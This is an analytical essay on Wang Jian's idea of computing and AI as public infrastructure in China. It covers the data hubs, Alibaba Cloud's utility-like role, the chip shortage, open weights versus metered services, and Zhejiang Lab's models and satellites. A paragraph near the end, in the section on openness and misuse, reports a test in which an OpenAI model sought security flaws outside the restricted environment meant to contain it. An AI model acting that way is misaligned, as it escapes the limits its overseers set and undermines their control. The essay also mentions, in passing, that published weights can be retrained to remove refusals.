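Dong Zhu, Dong Siying and Ma Pengfei (2026), in *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素*, tested whether the hubs helped companies to use data. They used 24,146 yearly observations of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2014 and 2023, leaving out those that sell computing. They used language models to score each company's annual report for how far it discussed developing and using data. They then compared the change in scores after 2021 in the hub regions with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences.

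Scores in the hub regions rose by an extra 0.0101, or 12.9% of the average score. The estimate is statistically significant, and the two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Because annual reports can be exaggerated, the researchers repeated the test with digital technology patents and again found a positive effect.

The extra tests do not fix a limit in the study's design, which counts a company as treated if it is based in a hub region, even though the project was meant to let companies use computing from somewhere else. A firm that rents capacity in Guizhou from a province without a hub would count as untreated, while a Guizhou firm that rents none would count as treated. The hub regions also include Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where government attention and new AI businesses were growing anyway. The result is therefore better evidence about being in a favoured region than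 about having access to cheap computing. The data end in 2023, so they cover only the first years of construction.

The distribution of the gains matters more for Wang's claim. The effect was clearer among large companies, in provinces with more developed markets and in cities that opened more public data. The eastern hubs gained more than the western ones. Some of these comparisons rest on a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other, which does not prove that the groups differ. The pattern is still plausible, because a company needs engineers and usable data to benefit from cheap computing. The sample also included only companies big enough to be listed, so the study doesn't cover the small firms that a public service would most need to reach. Dong and colleagues recommend more vouchers and technical training for small firms.

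### The duties of a public utility

A public utility has to serve all customers at regulated prices, and it commonly also has to treat similar customers alike and keep the service running. Alibaba Cloud meets these requirements unevenly.

Computing comes closest to being a public service in its continuity. Deloitte treats guaranteed availability of between 99.9% and 99.999% as the mark of a real cloud supplier. The lower figure allows almost nine hours of failure a year and the higher one about five minutes. But these contractual guarantees do not oblige a supplier to keep an unprofitable service open. Computing falls further short on universal supply. Customers who can pay can usually sign up, but the 2023 action plan only encourages local governments to provide affordable computing to small firms and research institutes.

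Prices have fallen without a regulator, but Alibaba Cloud is also free to raise them. Shortly before Wang's 2024 interview, the company cut its list prices by more than 20% on average and by as much as 55%. Wang denied that this was a price war and attributed the cuts to lower costs.

Equal treatment is the hardest test, because Alibaba competes with some of its customers. Chan (2026) reported in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* that Alibaba's Zhenwu chips supply both the company and its cloud clients. Alibaba also plans to train a model two to four times the size of its current largest. Baichuan, a Chinese start-up, built its own models on Alibaba's cloud. When chips are scarce, companies like Baichuan cannot rent the ones Alibaba keeps for its own models. Alibaba can allocate chips according to its commercial interest, whereas a utility would have to follow a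 rule.

In September 2026 Alibaba said it would expand its data centres worldwide to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, and its chief executive, Wu Yongming, cited "very strong" customer demand (China Daily, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*, 2026). By comparison, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all China's data centres at just over 24 gigawatts.

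Defenders of the commercial model can reasonably reply that utilities carry special duties largely because a town has room for only one set of power lines, so customers cannot go elsewhere, whereas cloud customers can. Fang pointed out that faster links between cities now let a model developer buy computing from several companies and use it together. The annual price of a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing had fallen in two years from over a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000 yuan. He argued that competition on top of a state-built network would bring both innovation and lower costs. Many countries organise electricity in a similar way, with a regulated grid and competing generators.

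The argument depends on suppliers having spare capacity. If every supplier is full, customers who are turned away have no alternative, and no supplier needs to cut prices. Competition also does little for customers whom no supplier expects to serve profitably. Everlyn and colleagues found that a single big technology company leases about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, so even a market with dozens of operators may leave small buyers waiting behind larger ones.

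### The chip shortage

In 2024 Wang thought China had enough computing for the time being. He compared training a model to writing a novel and computing capacity to notebooks. One notebook would not hold a novel, but new ones were arriving faster than the writer could fill them. He accepted that there would be a gap in the long run but warned against letting anxiety about it spread.

In 2025 Tencent spent less on equipment than it had planned because it could not buy enough graphics chips, and in June 2026 Tang said that the supply of computing was holding back the use of AI. Wang's two predictions are in tension here. His notebooks were for training, but if models came to use most of the computing, as motors use most of the current, their everyday use was bound to strain the supply.

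Wang thought China could respond to the American export controls that keep the most advanced chips out of the country. He said progress in AI chips was mostly a matter of piling up more material, and China could find its own way to do that. Huawei has done so with clusters of up to 15,488 chips. But software cannot make up for weak chips as easily as some cloud promoters suggest. Deloitte says Alibaba's system gets as much work out of 100 Chinese chips as out of 75 mainstream ones, although each Chinese chip has only 15% of a mainstream chip's performance. At that rate, 100 Chinese chips should equal 15 mainstream ones. Good scheduling can reduce idle time, but it cannot make a chip five times as fast. For the claim to make sense, the 15% must describe something other than the chip's full speed.

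China is also short of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In that case, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, or about 99 times as much computing in total.

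Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

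Better pooling would ease China's shortage of computing but not end it. If the country's AI centres average close to 60% utilisation, running them at full capacity would yield about two-thirds more computing. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The shortage also limits what China can offer other countries. In September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

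## AI as shared infrastructure and the control of access, 2025 and 2026

China has few AI chips to spare for other countries, but it can give them trained models, which cost almost nothing to copy. In March 2026 Wang said that the race between China and the United States mattered less than which country could contribute more to the world through AI. *China leads global AI development with its open-weight models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he thought China's open-source approach put it in the best position to do so. In another interview that month, on Huanqiu, he still spoke of competition, saying that both countries had seen the same sea and the question now was who swam faster.

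### What open weights give away

Wang also said "open source" is usually the wrong name for what Chinese companies release. Open-source software comes with the code its programmers wrote, so other people can read it and rebuild the program. AI developers more often publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and keep the training data to themselves. Anyone can download the weights, run them and train them further, but can't use them to rebuild the model from scratch.

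Wang thinks open weights give away more than open code because they share the computing and electricity that went into training, as well as a programmer's ideas. He had already described this in September 2025 as a change from opening code to opening resources, according to 李 (2025) in *2025外滩大会*.

Open weights spare users the expense of training a model, but not of running it. A model with 236 billion parameters, the size of Zhejiang Lab's own science model, fills 472 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so holding it in memory takes six chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would cut that to two chips but reduce its quality somewhat. Anyone without the chips has to rent them, so open weights add to the demand for computing as a public service. Alibaba gains from this because it publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models and also sells the cloud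 computing that can run them.

Jiang cites a study by MIT and the AI company Hugging Face which found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of open-model downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models for 15.8%. Jiang also cites a Microsoft report that gives DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, between 11% and 14% of the market in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. Downloads are a loose measure of use, and a market share may include people who use DeepSeek's free chatbot without downloading a model. Still, the figures support Wang's claim that Chinese models reach countries that could not afford to train their own.

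### From raw data to tokens

By September 2026 Wang was applying the formula's language to AI. In Zhejiang Daily's *下一个十年，杭州技术创新的锚点是科学数据* (2026), he called AI a global public good (公共产品) that should become infrastructure benefiting the whole world. He called data the natural resource of the digital age and AI the tool with the best chance of using it well. His book had called data both a natural resource and a means of production, but here he left out the second description, a Marxist term that raises the question of who owns the data.

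Wang hoped that data would let people use less of everything else. He returned to a question from his City Brain years, whether cities could live well on 10% of today's resources, and said only AI could make this possible. In a speech in Shanghai that month, he suggested that one kilowatt-hour used for AI might save ten elsewhere (陈, 2026, *阿里云创始人王坚最新发声：不要跟AI较劲*), but he gave no calculation to support the ratio.

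A model cannot use raw data until software has turned it into tokens. Wang translates this step, "tokenization", as 脱壳, or husking, comparing it to removing the husk from rice so that people can eat it. With text, the software gives each token a number from a fixed list. The model then converts each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that places the token in a mathematical space. During training, tokens that people use in similar ways move close together in that space.

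Wang wants models to represent scientific measurements in the same space as text and computer code. A star's spectrum, for example, records its brightness at thousands of wavelengths. Software could divide the spectrum into short stretches and turn each into a vector, so a model could process the measurements and an astronomer's question together. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Wang said that the future lay in making scientific data a "first-class component" of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) rather than in ever-bigger language models (Yicai Global, 2026).

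Wang applies his old distinction between raw data and second-hand information to AI. In his view, the text used to train language models is second-hand, and he likes an internet user's joke that AI has been eating what humans have already chewed. Zhejiang Lab (2026) estimates that 75% of the information in geoscience is not in text. The argument is much weaker for mathematics, where text contains most of the subject.

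The comparison to husking rice is slightly misleading, because a miller knows which part of the grain is food. Software can normally convert text to tokens and back without loss, but converting measurements into a limited set of tokens usually discards fine detail, and someone has to decide which detail to discard. A faint dip in a spectrum might be noise or a sign of a planet, so a badly designed tokenizer could remove the surprises for which Wang values raw data.

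The term "natural resource" suits starlight better than it suited Alibaba's shopping records, which customers produced. But it does not suit all scientific data. Genos, one of the models to come out of Zhejiang Lab's training courses, deals with the human genome. Genomes come from people, so using them again raises questions of consent and payment.

### Zhejiang Lab's models

The lab's main attempt to carry out this idea is 021, a science foundation model with 236 billion parameters. Science and Technology Daily's *之江实验室的“二次创业”* (2026) reported in November that the lab had also built a cluster of 10,000 AI chips and a hub giving access to more than 60 petabytes (60 million gigabytes) of open data in over 2,000 scientific datasets. The article includes no test results for 021, and the model's size is weak evidence of whether it does better science than a model trained mostly on text.

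GeoGPT, a model for geoscientists, has a clearer record of use. The lab released it openly in April 2025 at the annual meeting of the European Geosciences Union. GeoGPT had served 56,000 researchers in 145 countries by July 2026, according to Xinhua, and 60,000 by November. These figures don't measure how often researchers use it or what they have discovered with it.

The lab's slides from March 2026 also mention a GeoGPT Governance Committee as an example of the lab's part in global governance of science and technology, but do not list the committee's members or powers. How much the committee could control depends on how people get the model. The lab can probably count users in 145 countries only because they use a service it hosts. A committee could set rules for that service, such as how GeoGPT treats unpublished data that researchers upload, but could not enforce them on a copy that a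 university had downloaded.

### Why compute in orbit

The Three-Body Computing Constellation is the lab's most ambitious project and the most literal extension of Wang's formula, since its computing satellites are meant as infrastructure for others to use. It is named after the physics problem of predicting how three bodies move under each other's gravity. The lab put the first 12 satellites into orbit on 14 May 2025, 287 days after approving the project.

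Wang wants to put computing in space because of a communications bottleneck. *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道* (戴, 2026) reports that satellite sensors now record far more than the satellites' radio links and the available ground stations can handle, and that less than a tenth of the useful data reaches the ground. In Phoenix's *王坚：把算力送上太空，让每个年轻人都能成为创造者* (2026), Wang said the two options were to bring the data down or send the computing up, and that the first was almost impossible with current technology.

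For example, an ordinary satellite photographs a region and sends the picture down before anyone knows that clouds covered the target. A satellite with a suitable model can detect the clouds, abandon the task and try again on a later pass. Two of the first satellites also carry detectors for cosmic X-rays. By identifying gamma-ray bursts on board, they cut the data they send from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes, and cut processing time from hours to seconds. In November 2025 the constellation detected a fire in north-west China during routine photography and classified it as probable straw burning. The lab and its partners reported these results.

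Wang's favourite example shows a drawback of processing data on board satellites. An 18-year-old American high-school pupil made an astronomical discovery in public data from a retired satellite that nobody had designed for that purpose. If the satellite had sent down only its conclusions, the pupil would have had no such archive to search. The objection is weaker where the alternative is to lose nine-tenths of the data anyway. A satellite can also still send raw samples of anything unusual, although the on-board model would determine which data count as unusual.

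The lab's satellite constellation is useful because its computing is close to the data, but it will not relieve China's shortage of computing. The lab plans a total of 1,000 POPS from 1,000 satellites (a POPS is a million billion operations a second). That is less than 1% of the capacity of Hohhot's data centres, and the operations counted in POPS are usually simpler than those used to measure the data centres.

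Satellite launches have been much slower than Wang intended. He planned to launch 50 satellites in 2025 but launched 12, partly because a rocket failed and destroyed the satellites it was carrying. In March 2026 he expected the lab and its partners to have more than 50 in place that year, but by 23 November they had 17. The software has moved faster, with 10 AI models tested in orbit by March and 28 by November.

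Wang's targets are still 100 satellites in 2027 and 1,000 in 2032, enough for one to pass over any place on Earth every three minutes. So far the constellation has grown by about one satellite a month. Reaching 100 by the end of 2027 would take more than six a month, and getting from there to 1,000 by the end of 2032 would take 15. Hangzhou's Yunqi Town can support production of about 300 satellites a year, according to *灵境星座”数贸会首亮相，杭州AI向天延伸* (汪 and 刘, 2026). Launches and money therefore look like tighter limits than manufacturing.

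It is less clear who will decide how people use the network. Zhejiang Lab is a non-profit body that neither builds nor owns satellites, and 26 companies joined the first mission. Under its Olive Leaf plan, the lab promises to make computing in space a fair and globally accessible resource for science, according to China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天* (2026). Wang has also praised Lingjing, a separate constellation of 1,000 satellites planned in Hangzhou at a cost of about 30 billion yuan. A central state aerospace group owns 49% of it, and three levels of local government own 51%. Satellites that can spot burning straw can observe much else, and giving scientists access would not give people on the ground any say in what the satellites record. City Brain's cameras had the same problem.

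### Metered services and released weights

Wang uses "public good" for AI in general, and the lab uses it for both its models and its satellites. In economics, a public good is nonrival, as data is, and nobody can exclude people from it. Released weights come close to meeting both conditions. A hosted model or a satellite network meets neither, because its capacity is limited and its operator can turn people away. So the phrase covers two ways of spreading AI that differ in who controls access.

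Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can govern AI through computing because regulators can detect and count large quantities of chips, suppliers can deny access to them, and very few companies make them. Much of this applies to a metered AI service. To bill its customers, the supplier has to record each account and how much it uses. It can also refuse a dangerous request, close an account, or replace a faulty model for every customer at once. A government can require all of this by giving orders to one company.

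Wang's comparison with electricity fails here because a power company knows how many kilowatt-hours a household uses but not what for, while the supplier of a hosted model receives the request itself. The supplier may promise not to read or store the request, but customers depend on that promise. The supplier can also use the same equipment to stop a criminal or to cut off a critic, a competitor or a whole country.

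Releasing a model's weights gives its users most of the control. Suppose a water institute in Uganda uses a Chinese model to forecast floods. If it uses a hosted service, the supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model during the rainy season, and either government can block access. If the institute runs the weights on its own machines, nobody can take the model away, and the institute's data can stay in the building. But nobody can recall the model if it turns out to have a dangerous flaw, and a user with bad intentions can train it further to remove its refusals without anyone noticing.

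The developer keeps one form of control because it can stop publishing new versions, which would leave the institute dependent on an ageing model. If the institute had to rent chips, it would also pay by usage again, although a company that rents out chips usually sees less of what a customer does than a company that runs the model itself.

Chinese policy has not resolved this tension. Fu Hongyu, who heads AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, says that Chinese regulation covers services as well as models, according to National Business Daily's *摒弃“价格战”表象，开源生态与敏捷治理将重塑AI产业格局* (2026). This approach works for a chatbot offered in China, but hardly for a copy of a model running abroad. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times, with technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse, Xinhua reported. Monitoring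 and emergency response require someone who can observe a system and stop it, which is hardest with China's most widely shared models.

### Openness and misuse

Fu's commercial case for openness is that free models lower the cost of entry for small firms, which can adapt them to narrow uses and challenge large companies' technical monopoly. Alibaba has an interest in that argument, but the reasoning is sound because almost no small firm can train a large model. Wang drew a similar lesson from DeepSeek in May 2025, saying that overlooked small teams could achieve breakthroughs (Chen, 2025, *AI's Future Belongs to Young People, Alibaba Cloud's Founder Says*).

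Researchers also benefit from access to the weights, because they can examine a model's inner workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and retrain the model on data they are not allowed to send to a supplier. Wang's story of the high-school pupil is mainly evidence for open data, though it is often taken as support for open AI. A government can provide open data whatever it decides about weights.

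The main argument against openness is that criminals get the same benefits. In April 2026, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell met in London and warned that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为* (2026). The warning was about AI in general, but published weights would give such groups a model that no supplier could switch off.

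Fu argued for stronger defence. During a test, an OpenAI model had gone looking for security flaws on its own, outside the restricted environment meant to contain it. Fu said the episode exposed an imbalance between attack and defence. National Business Daily reported that Fu wanted AI to help secure essential networks and thought China's open models showed promise for this.

Metering is not a complete safeguard, because a supplier that knows the name on an account does not always know who is using it. A criminal could use a stolen or resold account, though the supplier could close it on discovering the abuse. The scientists' deadline is April 2027, so it is too early to judge their warning.

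Wang told Huanqiu that many people think Chinese and American AI are a few months apart. If so, an ability that an American company restricts to approved customers could soon appear in weights that anyone can download. The most important difference is that the company can tighten its restrictions when it learns of a new danger, whereas a developer that publishes weights has to make the right decision beforehand. That is a good reason to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, but a much weaker reason to withhold models that lack them.

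### Wang on risk

Wang has said little in public about the risks of AI. In July 2025 he rejected the labels "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence", which refer to systems that match or surpass humans at all intellectual tasks. He compared AI's growth to a child's progress from kindergarten to a doctorate, with no fundamental break. "It just means you get more capability. That's it," he said, according to Benzinga's *Alibaba Cloud Pioneer Says He Doesn't Like AGI, ASI Classifications*.

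His remarks in 2026 were mostly about work. At a forum in July he said, "Technology should augment human capabilities, not simply replace them," according to China Daily's *WAIC holds AI for science forum* (2026). *人是AI发展的出发点和目的地* (刘, 刘 and colleagues, 2026) reported that later that month he said AI should serve people better and the AI era called for more care for people. In September he told an audience in Shanghai that AI would not, could not and should not replace people. He preferred to think of it as machine intelligence, which, like the telescope, would help people rediscover their own limits. He also expected AI to use electricity more efficiently over time, as lighting had from early bulbs to LEDs.

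The same speech contains his most direct reference to risk. Zhidongxi's *王坚外滩大会露天对话“年青人”* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that thinking about AI as young people do means acting without first calculating every risk. He was praising boldness in research and invention, not opposing safety rules. None of these reported remarks addresses the misuse of open weights, the loss of human control over AI or what regulators should do. Others at the July forum did raise such matters. The Princeton statistician Fan Jianqing, for example, said that progress in AI had to go together with work on job losses, ethical safety and effective human control.
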